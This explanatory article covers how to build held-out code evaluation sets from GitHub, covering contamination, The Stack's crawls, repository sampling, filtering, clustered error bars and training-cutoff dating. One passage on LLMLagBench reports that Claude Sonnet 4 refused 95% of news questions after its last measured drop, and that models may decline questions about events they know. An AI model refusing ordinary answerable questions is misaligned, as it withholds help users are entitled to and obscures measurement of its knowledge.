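# Building held-out code test sets from public repositories

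## How public code reaches training data

A held-out code set is a collection of source files, or of programming tasks built from them, that was not used to train the language model being tested. Researchers use such sets to measure how well a model predicts, writes or repairs code. They usually take the files from public projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, where the companies that train models also get much of their training code. Most of the work in building a held-out set is therefore finding out which public code was in a model's training data.

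A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a pretraining corpus, the large body of text and code on which its developers first train it. It picks up general patterns this way, but it also memorises some passages outright. If a test file was in the corpus, a high score on that file could reflect skill or memory, and we can't tell which from the score alone. This problem is usually called contamination, meaning that test data, or close copies of it, are in the model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating. Code is especially exposed because programmers copy so much of it, and the studies that Chopra reviews in *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) found that models memorise a passage more often the more times it recurs in training.

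Developers usually divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The validation set stays out of training, but developers score the model on it repeatedly while they choose settings and data mixes, so their choices gradually come to suit those files. The test set is for the final measurement only. Validation and test sets both count as held-out, but only for the model they were kept from. According to *Byte Language Models* (2026), the validation set for text prediction for the open model OLMo 3 contains 18,523 documents from sources such as Wikipedia and The Stack. The Stack is a public code corpus that anyone can train on, so some of those documents may well be in another model's training data.

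### Repositories, commits and hashes

A repository is a project's folder together with the revision history of each file in it. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files, with its author and time. A project can have several parallel versions, called branches. New work goes to the default branch, usually "main", unless a contributor picks another. GitHub's glossary defines a fork as a personal copy of another user's repository that stays connected to the original.

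Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, computes a content hash for every file, a short fingerprint of its bytes. It writes a header (the word "blob", the file's size and a null byte), appends the contents, and runs SHA-1 over the result. For example, the 16 characters "what is up, doc?" produce a 40-character hash that starts with bd9dbf5a. Identical bytes give the same hash in any repository and under any file name, so exact copies are easy to find. One extra space gives a completely different hash, so the method misses near copies.

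### Predicting files and fixing repositories

The simpler use of a held-out set is to measure how well a model predicts raw files. The model reads a file as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position $t$ it assigns a probability $p_t$ to the correct next token. The total loss in bits is $L = -\sum_t \log_2 p_t$. For a file with $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes, perplexity is $2^{L/N}$ and bits per byte is $L/B$, and lower is better for both.

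Researchers prefer bits per byte to perplexity when they compare models with different tokenizers (the components that cut text into tokens), because perplexity depends on how the text is split. For example, one model's tokenizer might split a 1,200-byte file into 400 tokens, which the model encodes at 1.5 bits each, or 600 bits in all. Its perplexity is $2^{1.5}$, about 2.8, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A second model's tokenizer might split the same file into 300 longer tokens, which that model encodes at 2 bits each. The total is again 600 bits, so both models score 0.5 bits per byte, but the second model's perplexity is 4.

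The correction is only partial, though. *Parameter Golf* (2026) follows the common view that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer, and gives typical figures of 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, reject that view. An untrained model that gives every token equal probability spends $\log_2 V$ bits per token, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. That is 10/2.4, or about 4.2 bits per byte, for the smaller vocabulary and 13/3.7, or about 3.5, for the larger one, so the model with the larger vocabulary scores much better even though neither has learned anything. Among trained models with different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo also found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on two coding benchmarks (−0.22 and −0.28). It seems safest to treat small gaps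 between models with different tokenizers as uninformative. The objection is weaker when a researcher compares one model's loss on two groups of similar files, since the tokenizer stays the same.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for the other use, the repository task. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with a project, and the pull request that resolved it, which is a code change that a contributor proposed and the maintainers merged. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch. The evaluators then apply the patch and run tests that the model did not receive. The original human-written change, called the gold patch, is the reference solution, but a model may solve the task differently.

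Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average gold patch changes 33 lines in 1.7 files. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) defines success as making the tests that failed before the fix pass without breaking those that already passed. Later benchmarks, which *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys, extend the design to other languages and to new features, or make the tasks more reliable, as SWE-bench Verified does.

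A repository task can leak in more ways than a raw file can. The corpus may contain the issue text, the gold patch, or the tests, and any copy of the project from after the merge is likely to contain the fixed code. Chopra traced the fixes behind SWE-bench through their projects' histories and found that they appeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files they changed.

### One file's path through The Stack

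The Stack is the best-documented route from GitHub to a training corpus. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, produced the first two versions, and Hugging Face released the third in 2026. This section uses the example of parser.py, a file in a small, permissively licensed public project from 2019.

To build version 1 of *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) started with GH Archive, a public log of GitHub events such as forks and comments. They listed every repository with an event between January 2015 and March 2022, 220.92 million in total. Between November 2021 and June 2022 they cloned 137.36 million of these; owners had deleted others or made them private. The clones held 51.76 billion files, but only 5.28 billion were distinct by Git hash, and the corpus stored one copy of each. They then checked licences and removed near-duplicates.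 The release has no test split, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* warns that near-duplicates can leak across splits that users make themselves.

For version 2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, instead used Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that periodically crawls code-hosting sites. They took the latest commit on each project's main branch from the archive's index of 6 September 2023. Their copy of parser.py was therefore the file as it stood at the archive's last visit to the project, which could be well before September.

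For version 3, Hugging Face went back to crawling GitHub directly. Its repository list combined every repository in GH Archive's event data with every GitHub address in Software Heritage's index of 18 May 2025. The crawler downloaded one snapshot of each repository's default branch at its newest commit, without history, and skipped forks with fewer than five stars (users' bookmarks). The crawl ended on 7 August 2025. If the project was still public, the crawler downloaded one copy of parser.py as it stood at the time and recorded the exact commit.

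| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of repositories | GH Archive | Software Heritage | GH Archive and Software Heritage lists, direct crawl |
| End of collection | June 2022 | September 2023 | 7 August 2025 |
| Full corpus | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training subset | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |

The full crawl for version 3 covers 224 million repositories, but the headline figure of 4.9 trillion tokens covers only a filtered training subset from 173 million of them. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the page for the full corpus, lists 43.9 billion file entries in the crawl. Of these, 28.3 billion are stubs without contents, used for binary files, files above 5 megabytes and files in no recognised language. The corpus identifies each file by a SHA-1 hash of its text alone, whereas Git's own hash also includes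 a header. The two hashes never match, so anyone looking up a test file in the corpus has to compute the SHA-1 hash of its text.

A developer who never crawled GitHub may still have trained on parser.py through The Stack. BigCode trained its StarCoder models on the dataset's first two versions, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a report by DeepLearning.AI, names Nvidia and JetBrains among other companies that used them. Newer corpora also reuse the files. *Common Corpus* (2025) took its 283 billion tokens of code from versions 1 and 2, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) drew on version 2.

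### Other ways in

The Stack keeps one snapshot per repository, but this practice is far from universal. Chopra describes a shift towards training on commit history, which includes many successive versions of a file or the changes between them. One such dataset, CommitPack, pairs the contents of a file before and after each of 57.7 million commits. A test builder who checks only the newest version of a file would miss this material.

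Issues and pull requests are another source of training data, which is a concern for repository tasks because SWE-bench built its tasks from these records. Lozhkov and colleagues added both to the training data of StarCoder2. Their pull-request records combine the title, description, reviewers' comments and changed lines. From roughly 300 million pull requests they kept 3.3 million, all approved or merged, and they limited projects with more than 1,000 eligible requests to about 100 each. Most fixes in a large project were therefore not included as pull requests, but the fixed code could still enter with the ordinary snapshot.

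Package registries such as PyPI and npm distribute the source files of libraries, so a crawler can collect a library without using GitHub. From the registries, Lozhkov and colleagues took documentation rather than packages. They also gathered manuals from project websites, programming pages from existing web crawls, and about 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers. Documentation often reproduces a project's code, and tutorials and blog posts quote it. Lozhkov and colleagues searched most of their code data for the text of several known benchmarks and removed the matches, but they did not search the documentation.

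Mirrors are complete copies of a repository, often on another host. If somebody downloads a project and uploads it to GitHub as a new repository, GitHub doesn't record it as a fork, so a rule about forks and stars won't catch it. Release notes contain less code, but they list what changed in each version and may describe the bug that a model must fix in a repository task.

### Open and closed corpora

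How much of this outsiders can check depends on whether they can search the model's training data. If they can, the model is open-corpus; if not, it is closed-corpus, even if its weights are downloadable. In 2024, Lozhkov and colleagues classed OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM as open-corpus, whereas the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder had released the weights but not the training data. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini had released neither. In 2026, Hugging Face still held that developers never release the training data for most code models.

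A search of an open corpus can miss copies of a file if it covers only the source files. StarCoder2's largest version trained on 913 billion unique tokens, of which 775 billion were source files from Software Heritage. The other 138 billion or so came from pull requests, issues, notebooks, documentation and general text, any of which could contain a copy of parser.py. For a model whose corpus is closed, The Stack can serve as a rough substitute. A match there makes it fairly likely that the model's developers had the file too, since they could crawl the same public repositories. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that they didn't have it, because they may have crawled later, kept the commit history, or collected code from outside GitHub.

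## Drawing a sample of repositories and files from GitHub

GitHub holds far more code than anyone could score a model on, so the builder of a held-out set has to sample it. Readers usually take the resulting score to describe something broader, such as Python code or open-source software in general, and whether it does depends on how the builder chose the projects. Most of the evidence on this comes from software engineering researchers, who sampled GitHub long before language models could write useful code.

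### Population, frame and sample

The builder should first write down the population, meaning all the code that the score is supposed to describe. The sampling frame is the list from which the builder draws, and it nearly always leaves out part of the population. Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* that this creates two inferences. The inference from the sample to the frame is statistical, since a random draw lets us calculate a margin of error. The inference from the frame to the population requires an argument about what the frame leaves out, and a larger sample doesn't help with that.

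In their worked example, Lefeuvre and colleagues start with 27.1 million repositories from the Software Heritage archive and keep those with a commit after 1 January 2023. They split these into 475,832 projects with fewer than five committers and 174,563 with five or more, and draw 10,000 at random from each group. This stratified sample guarantees enough projects with large teams, but they make up half of the sample and only 27% of the active projects. A plain average over all 20,000 would give them too much weight unless the researcher weights the two groups by their real sizes. The same applies to any held-out set with equal numbers of files per language.

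In *The Fault in Our Stars*, Maj, Muroya and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to state the population, give a rule that a program can apply to decide whether a project belongs to it, describe how they drew the sample, argue that the sample is representative, and publish whatever others need to repeat the sampling. Many papers fall short of this. Lefeuvre and colleagues examined 65 papers from a conference on mining software repositories. Of the 35 that had sampled repositories, 11 described the procedure too vaguely for anyone to reconstruct it. Some, for example, required a sufficient number of commits without giving the number.

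### What each frame misses

| Frame | What it lists | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub search | Public repositories that match a query today | Results after the first 1,000; deleted and private projects |
| GH Archive | Repositories with a logged event in the chosen period | Projects with no public activity in that period |
| Software Heritage | Repositories archived from GitHub and other hosts | Projects it has never visited; changes since its last visit |
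| An existing crawl | Repositories that an earlier crawler kept | Anything newer than the crawl or removed by its filters |

GitHub's own search returns at most 1,000 results per query, which limits its use as a sampling frame. These results are not a random selection, because they are sorted by best match by default, according to GitHub's documentation, *REST API endpoints for search*. If a query runs too long, GitHub returns only the matches found so far and flags that the results may be incomplete.

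The usual way to get around the cap is to split the query by creation date, as Logiover's *How to Scrape GitHub Repository Data in 2026*, a vendor's guide, recommends. To list every Python repository created in 2026, for example, a builder's program can start by querying January, which has far more than 1,000 matches. GitHub's response includes the total number of matches, so the program can keep halving the period until each part has fewer than 1,000. It then downloads all the results for each period and combines them into one list. At 100 results per request and 30 requests a minute, listing a million repositories takes at least five and a half hours. The builder has to draw the random sample from the combined list, because taking the top few results from each period would favor repositories that GitHub ranks highly.

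Sampling repositories first, then downloading them and picking files, works better than searching for files directly. GitHub's code search covers only default branches and files under 384 KB, and every query must contain a search term, so it cannot list all the files in a language.

GH Archive, the event log behind the first version of The Stack, has no such cap, but it goes out of date as owners delete projects. Maj and colleagues found that about 17% of the addresses in GHTorrent, a now defunct database also built on GitHub's events, led to dead projects. The number of new projects in their data also dropped sharply in 2015 and stayed flat until 2019, and they could not tell whether GHTorrent or their own downloader had missed some.

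Software Heritage is the better frame if the population is all open-source software, because it also covers smaller hosts. An existing crawl is the most convenient frame because the files are already downloaded, but model developers may have trained on it. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, used the same public GitHub dataset as the developers of Meta's LLaMA model, which let them select only projects under licences that those developers had excluded.

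### Sorting by stars

Many researchers skip these steps and take the projects with the most stars. GitHub offers no public index of its repositories but can sort search results by stars, so sorting by stars is the easiest way to get a list. Maj and colleagues looked at 41 papers that used subsets of GitHub and found that 21 selected projects by stars and only five sampled at random.

One study compared the 1,000 most-starred projects in Java and in Python with random samples of a million Java and 200,000 Python projects. The median time between a project's first and latest commits was 2,581 days for the starred Java projects and 7 days for the random sample. For Python, the figures were 1,440 and 46 days. Starred projects were also larger and had more experienced developers. Many had been inactive for years but were still among the most-starred because projects rarely lose stars.

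Selecting repositories by stars skews a sample even after junk projects are removed, and it also lets some junk through. Maj and colleagues removed projects with fewer than 100 lines of code, 7 days of history or 10 commits, which eliminated 71% of the Java projects and 55% of the Python ones. The starred projects still did not resemble the remainder. Among the starred projects that scored lowest on size, age and similar measures, 43% of the Java ones were tiny projects such as interface widgets. Of the Python ones, 32% were extremely small and 21% were research code that had been developed elsewhere and then deposited on GitHub.

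Maj and colleagues then repeated several published studies with different samples. One study had concluded that Java programmers increasingly write long chains of method calls. Among starred projects, the share with chains of eight calls rose by 13% over the period, but in three random samples the change was −2%, 0.6% and 0.7%. They concede that a sample limited to more developed projects might show the effect. Another study's finding, that most Python code lacks type annotations, held up, but the starred projects contained close to 800,000 annotations in 2021 and the random sample fewer than 250,000. A starred sample can therefore give the right qualitative answer but very inaccurate numbers, which is a problem for a benchmark.

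*CodeDJ* (Maj, Siek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that other convenient rules can be just as risky. The researchers built a database for repeatable queries over GitHub projects and used it to re-examine a 2014 study of programming languages and bugs. That study fitted a regression to 50 popular projects in each of 17 languages, where a positive coefficient means that a language is associated with more bug fixes. The CodeDJ team refitted the regression on 1,000 random selections of 50 projects per language. For most languages, the coefficient was positive for some selections and negative for others, so whether a language looked good or bad could depend on which projects were drawn.

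They also tried six other plausible rules, such as taking the projects with the most commits or the most reported issues. Selecting the projects whose commits touched the most files gave significant coefficients for 14 languages, often with the opposite sign from the other rules, while selecting by stars gave only seven. The team attributed this to some rules selecting quite different projects from those the researcher had in mind, so it's worth checking the size and age of the selected projects before using them.

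Stars are an even worse guide for held-out sets, because model developers also use them to choose training data. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, report that the Pile, a large public training corpus, took its GitHub code from projects with more than 100 stars. They trained their own model, PolyCoder, on projects with at least 50. In the Java data of Maj and colleagues, a threshold of 10 stars removes 98% of projects, so a test set sorted by stars comes from the same small group that these corpora used. The Heap, a later dataset for testing code models, still sorts by stars. Programmers are also more likely to copy code from projects they have heard of, so a popular file probably has more copies elsewhere. Choosing obscure projects only partly solves these problems, because The Stack collected repositories whether or not they had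 stars.

### Filters and what they remove

Some filtering is unavoidable. *CodeDJ* cites a manual inspection in which 37% of GitHub projects were not for software development. But every filter also changes the population, and even filters that sound mild can change it drastically. Kotti and colleagues kept only projects with at least one star, one fork and a listed main language, and dropped rare languages, which cut their sampling frame from 757,642 projects to 114,160.

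Forks are the easiest to remove because GitHub records them, and github-code-search's *GitHub API limits* notes that code search leaves them out by default. Removing them barely affects how representative the sample is, except in the occasional case where a fork has replaced the original project. Removing forks can still leave many duplicates. The CodeDJ database excluded forks, but only 47 million of its 66 million commits were distinct.

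Near-empty files are common in an unfiltered sample. Most of the exact duplicates that Kotti and colleagues removed were blank Python package files and empty web pages. A minimum length, such as the 100 tokens that Xu and colleagues required of PolyCoder's training files, removes such files. However, models have little context near the start of a file, so short files tend to have a higher loss per byte, and excluding them makes a model look somewhat better than it is on the average file.

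Homework is harder to filter out because nothing labels it as homework. Researchers rely on indirect signs, such as few commits, a short history or no experienced contributor. They exclude homework because they can learn little about deployed software from beginners' mistakes, although a study of how people learn to program would need those mistakes. These filters also remove small finished tools and new projects. This is a problem for anyone building a test set from code written after a model was trained, because a minimum age of six months could remove much of that code.

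Generated files, which are written by a program, are often repetitive and easy to predict, so leaving them in can inflate a model's score. The developers of the model CodeParrot dropped files whose first five lines contained "auto-generated" or similar wording. They also dropped files with any line over 1,000 characters, an average line length over 100, or too few letters and digits. The line-length rules also remove handwritten files that contain long tables of data. Xu and colleagues didn't filter out generated files for PolyCoder because they couldn't tell how OpenAI had defined them for its Codex model.

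Vendored files are third-party files that a project has copied into its own repository, typically into a folder with a name like "vendor" or "node_modules". They are probably the most harmful files to leave in a held-out set. The same library may sit in thousands of other repositories, so a model has quite likely seen it, even if the project is obscure. Excluding the usual folders helps, but it misses library files pasted in among the project's own code. Excluding vendored files narrows the population to files that the projects' own developers wrote, which is usually what the builder wanted.

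### Drawing files and recording the draw

The builder can pool all the files from the filtered list and sample from the pool, or sample repositories first and then a few files from each. In a pooled sample, a project with 1,000 files is 100 times as likely to supply a given test file as a project with 10, and the mean score describes the average file. If the builder instead takes one file from each project, all projects count equally and the mean describes the average project. A builder who samples by project but wants the average file can weight each score by the number of files it represents, though this makes the estimate noisier when projects differ greatly in size.

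A list of repository addresses is not enough to repeat the draw. Maj and colleagues found that projects disappear, new commits change their contents, and GitHub has changed how it assigns languages several times. Star rankings are especially unstable. Over two months, one research team saw nearly 3,000 projects appear in a list of the top 1,000. The builder should therefore record the query and its date, the number of projects left after each filter, the random seed, and the commit, path and content hash of every file. Keeping a copy of the files also helps, where the licence allows it.

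Even a well-documented sample becomes less representative over time. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite a study of 1,991 repositories in which, for every property examined, the probability that its distribution stayed the same fell below 25% after five years. But if the sampling procedure is well documented, others can repeat it on newer projects.

### The PolyCoder evaluation set and its successors

Xu and colleagues assembled an early held-out set from GitHub to compare PolyCoder with other models. They sampled 100 random files in each of 12 languages and removed repositories that appeared in the GitHub part of the Pile, on which several of the models had trained. To compare models with different tokenizers, they summed each model's log-likelihood over a file and divided by the Pygments token count, which was the same for every model and so served the same purpose as a byte count.

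Xu and colleagues could not do the same check for Codex, because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. Codex may therefore have had an unfair advantage, which makes its better scores in most languages hard to interpret. That possibility also strengthens the one result that went against Codex, PolyCoder's lower perplexity in C. The check matched repositories rather than individual files, so a copy of a test file in another project could still have been in the Pile. Later models may also have been trained on the test files, since Xu and colleagues published them.

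No single test set has replaced PolyCoder's, but Kotti and colleagues sampled more carefully. They drew 72 projects for each of 14 languages, removed exact duplicates, and then sampled 161 files per language from as many projects as possible. The limit of 161 came from R, the language with the fewest files. The final set has 2,254 files from 881 projects.

For *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected newer code, from repositories created between May and November 2024. They removed near-duplicates and weighted the sample by repository category so that the most common languages would not dominate. They filtered the code with fixed rules rather than having a language model judge its quality, because a model might favour code that resembles the output of its own model family.

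*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collects new text for each edition. The July 2026 edition has 500 samples in each of 14 categories. Five count as code: Python, JavaScript, C++, Markdown and a group for other languages. The score is the size of the text after ideal compression by the model, as a percentage of its original size. This equals bits per byte divided by eight, written as a percentage. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 4.15% on Python, or about 0.33 bits per byte.

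### Why files from one repository count for less

Files in the same repository usually share authors, naming habits, libraries and subject matter. If a model does well on one of them, it will probably do well on the others, so the tenth file from a project adds much less information than the first file from a new one. The usual formulas for standard error assume independent observations, so they give error bars that are too narrow for such data.

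We can work out how much too narrow. Suppose each file's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores from the same repository have correlation $r$. The average of $m$ files from one repository contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each, so its variance is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)r].$$

If the files were independent, it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets, $1 + (m-1)r$, is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced. Dividing the number of files by the design effect gives the number of independent files that would be equally informative.

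If a builder draws 2,000 files from 100 repositories, 20 from each, and $r = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$. The sample is then equivalent to about 300 independent files, and the true standard error is about 2.6 times the naive one. Adding more files from the same repositories would hardly help, because as $m$ grows, the effective size approaches the number of repositories divided by $r$, which is 333 here. Drawing the same number of files from 1,000 repositories, two from each, lowers the design effect to 1.3 and raises the effective size to about 1,540. The builder has to download ten times as many repositories but score the same number of files.

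The true value of $r$ will vary with the language, the metric and the model, so it is better to estimate the error from the scores themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this. For $n$ files with scores $s_{i,c}$, where $c$ is the repository and $\bar{s}$ the overall mean, the formula is, for large $n$,

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

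The inner sum adds the deviations of a repository's files from the mean. If the files all lie on the same side of the mean, the sum is large and the standard error grows. If they scatter around it, the deviations mostly cancel. On real evaluations with groups of related questions, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times the naive ones, the largest corresponding to a design effect of about 9. To compare two models, Miller advises taking the difference between their scores on each item and clustering those differences, which removes much of the variation due to some projects being harder than others. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such calculations.

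The method becomes unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values whose paper reviews the statistics, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against standard confidence intervals for small evaluations with clustered questions. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks but only 12 projects. If each project supplied the same number of tasks and $r$ were only 0.05, those tasks would give about as much information as 220 independent ones. The small number of projects matters only when generalising to other projects, because it adds no sampling error to a claim about those 12 alone.

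Most builders want their results to generalise beyond the sampled repositories, so they should draw one to three files from each of many repositories, ideally many hundreds, and cluster the standard errors by repository. They first need to remove copies that appear in more than one repository, because clustering assumes that repositories are independent of one another.

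## Choosing code written after the training cutoff

The simplest way to find code that a model hasn't seen is to use code written after its developers collected the training data. This doesn't require access to the pretraining corpus, so it also works for models whose training data isn't public. Many recent code benchmarks use this method in some form.

A model cannot have trained on test code that was first written after a certain date if the model's training data contains nothing from after that date. Builders usually take the code's date from a GitHub timestamp and the training cutoff from the developer's documentation, and either can be wrong by months or years. Even when both dates are right, a new file may be unusually easy for the model if another AI model wrote it.

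### What the dates on GitHub record

Every Git commit has two dates. The author date is when somebody first made the change. The committer date is when somebody created the current version of the commit, for example by rewording its message or moving it to another branch. Both normally come from the clock on the contributor's computer, and Git lets users set either one to almost any value. People do this for harmless reasons, such as keeping the original dates when they import a project from an older version-control system.

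GitHub records two other dates. A push event shows when GitHub's servers received a set of commits, and GH Archive keeps a copy of the event. The repository creation date shows when the owner set up the repository on GitHub.

| Date | Who sets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Author date | The user | Can be any date; the default is the computer's clock |
| Committer date | The user | The same, and rewriting history makes old changes look new |
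| Push event | GitHub | Old code can arrive in a new push |
| Repository creation date | GitHub | Old code can go into a new repository, and new code into an old one |

GitHub's own dates are more trustworthy, but no timestamp can prove that code didn't exist earlier, which is what a test builder needs to know. A push on 10 March 2026, for example, proves only that the code existed by that day.

Suppose a student downloads the project containing parser.py, the 2019 file we followed through The Stack earlier, and uploads it to a new repository in March 2026 without its Git history. The author, committer, push and repository creation dates will all be March 2026, even though the file is seven years old and probably in several training corpora. If the student had kept the history, the author dates from 2019 would have revealed the file's age. Without it, only a search for the file's contents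 can find the older copy.

Filtering on author dates can also exclude good candidates for a held-out set. For example, a company may develop a project privately for five years and then publish it. The code is old, but a crawler could not have collected it from GitHub before publication. The relevant date is when the code first became available to the people who train models, which is usually when it became public.

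A sensible filter for raw files would require the creation date, first push and author date to all fall after the cutoff. It could also exclude files that arrived in one large initial commit, since developers usually add everything at once when they upload an existing project. This would exclude some new projects that developers uploaded only after finishing them. Files that grew over several weeks of small commits are more likely to be new, but they may still contain pasted code.

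Repository tasks have somewhat stronger evidence of their age. GitHub records when each issue was created, and the fix was probably written later because it responds to the issue. However, a developer may write the fix before filing the issue, or copy it from another branch. The rest of the codebase is usually much older than the task, so a model may know the project well without having seen the fix. That familiarity can help it find the right file, but a developer who has worked on the project would have the same familiarity.

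### When a model's training data ends

Developers usually give a training cutoff as a single month. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) were the first to test such dates systematically, in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

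For models trained on the Pile, perplexity was lowest, as expected, on versions from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because even a new crawl contains many old copies of articles. Deduplication had missed many of them because they differed slightly.

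An effective cutoff is the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. A held-out set chosen by this date can still overlap the training data. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, but its training data ran into 2023, so articles from 2021 would not have been a safe test set. The study didn't test code, but something similar probably happens with popular libraries, since so many repositories still contain old versions.

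*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measures training cutoffs by asking models about the news. Its 1,713 questions, drawn from some 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, are ones that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm divides the answers, in order of date, into periods with different average scores, adding a break only when the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty. A sharp drop in the average score suggests that the training data ends, or becomes much thinner, around that date.

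| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

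Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the one its developer stated. Developers' stated dates are more reliable, and for most models the last measured drop came in or before the stated month. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had a drop after their stated cutoff month, which suggests that they had learned about some later events. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was seven months. A builder who relied on the stated date could have included code from a period that the training data covered.

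Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops may have gone through several training stages, with the later stages adding smaller amounts of newer data. That is plausible for some models, but at least eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, have their first drop in the second half of February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web crawls that all nine use may have captured less news. Refusals also make the drops harder to interpret, because a model may decline to answer questions about recent events it knows about. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions.

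A measured cutoff earlier than the stated one is no reason to choose earlier test code. GPT-OSS-120B answers few questions correctly about news from after September 2023, but OpenAI may still have trained it on GitHub code from the first half of 2024. News questions can show that the training data runs later than the developer stated, but not that the code in it ends earlier.

Later training stages are a particular problem for repository tasks. After pretraining, developers often train a model to fix real issues and reward it when the tests pass, which requires many recent tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) published 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories for this purpose, built from issues created before May 2025. A developer could use them to train a model whose pretraining data ends in 2024, and the stated cutoff might not reflect the newer data. Other groups also continue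 to train released models, so a derived model may have been trained on newer data than the original.

The safest date is therefore the model's release date. If the developer has published the weights, code written after their release cannot have influenced them. This is less certain for models available only through a company's servers, because the company could change the model without changing its name. Using the release date also excludes code that the model probably never saw. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, 13 months after its stated cutoff, so using its release date excludes more than a year of such code.

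In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) had to compromise between these dates. They trained small models to complete code in Pharo, a language with only about 2,000 public repositories, and tested them on repositories created after 1 June 2024. One of their base models, Qwen2.5 Coder, had a cutoff of February 2024 and came out in September. The other, Mellum, came out in October, and its cutoff was unclear. Kier and colleagues considered June a reasonable date but said they could not guarantee that the test code was unseen. They gave no assurance for the two larger models they used for comparison, Qwen3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any leak into those two models would have raised their scores and so worked against the main result, which was that the small specialised models did better.

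### Benchmarks that keep adding new code

A fixed test set becomes less useful as new models are released, because its tasks eventually predate the models' training cutoffs. Live benchmarks add new tasks and record their dates, so users can choose a period after the cutoffs of the models they are comparing.

| Benchmark | Material | Size | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | GitHub issues and fixes | 860 Python tasks in June 2026 | Monthly at first, in larger batches since spring 2026 |
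| SWE-bench-Live | GitHub issues and fixes | 1,890 tasks in its 2025 conference version | 50 Python tasks a month |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 1,055 problems in its sixth release | Occasional releases |
| Uncheatable Eval | Raw files and other text | 500 samples in each of 14 categories in July 2026 | A new sample for each edition |

SWE-rebench takes issues and pull requests from GH Archive and clones the repositories. For the original release, Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 permissively licensed, mostly Python repositories and filtered them to about 153,400 candidates. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each project, and the team checked the tests much as in SWE-bench. For the benchmark itself, they selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026)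 gave a total of 860 tasks in June 2026.

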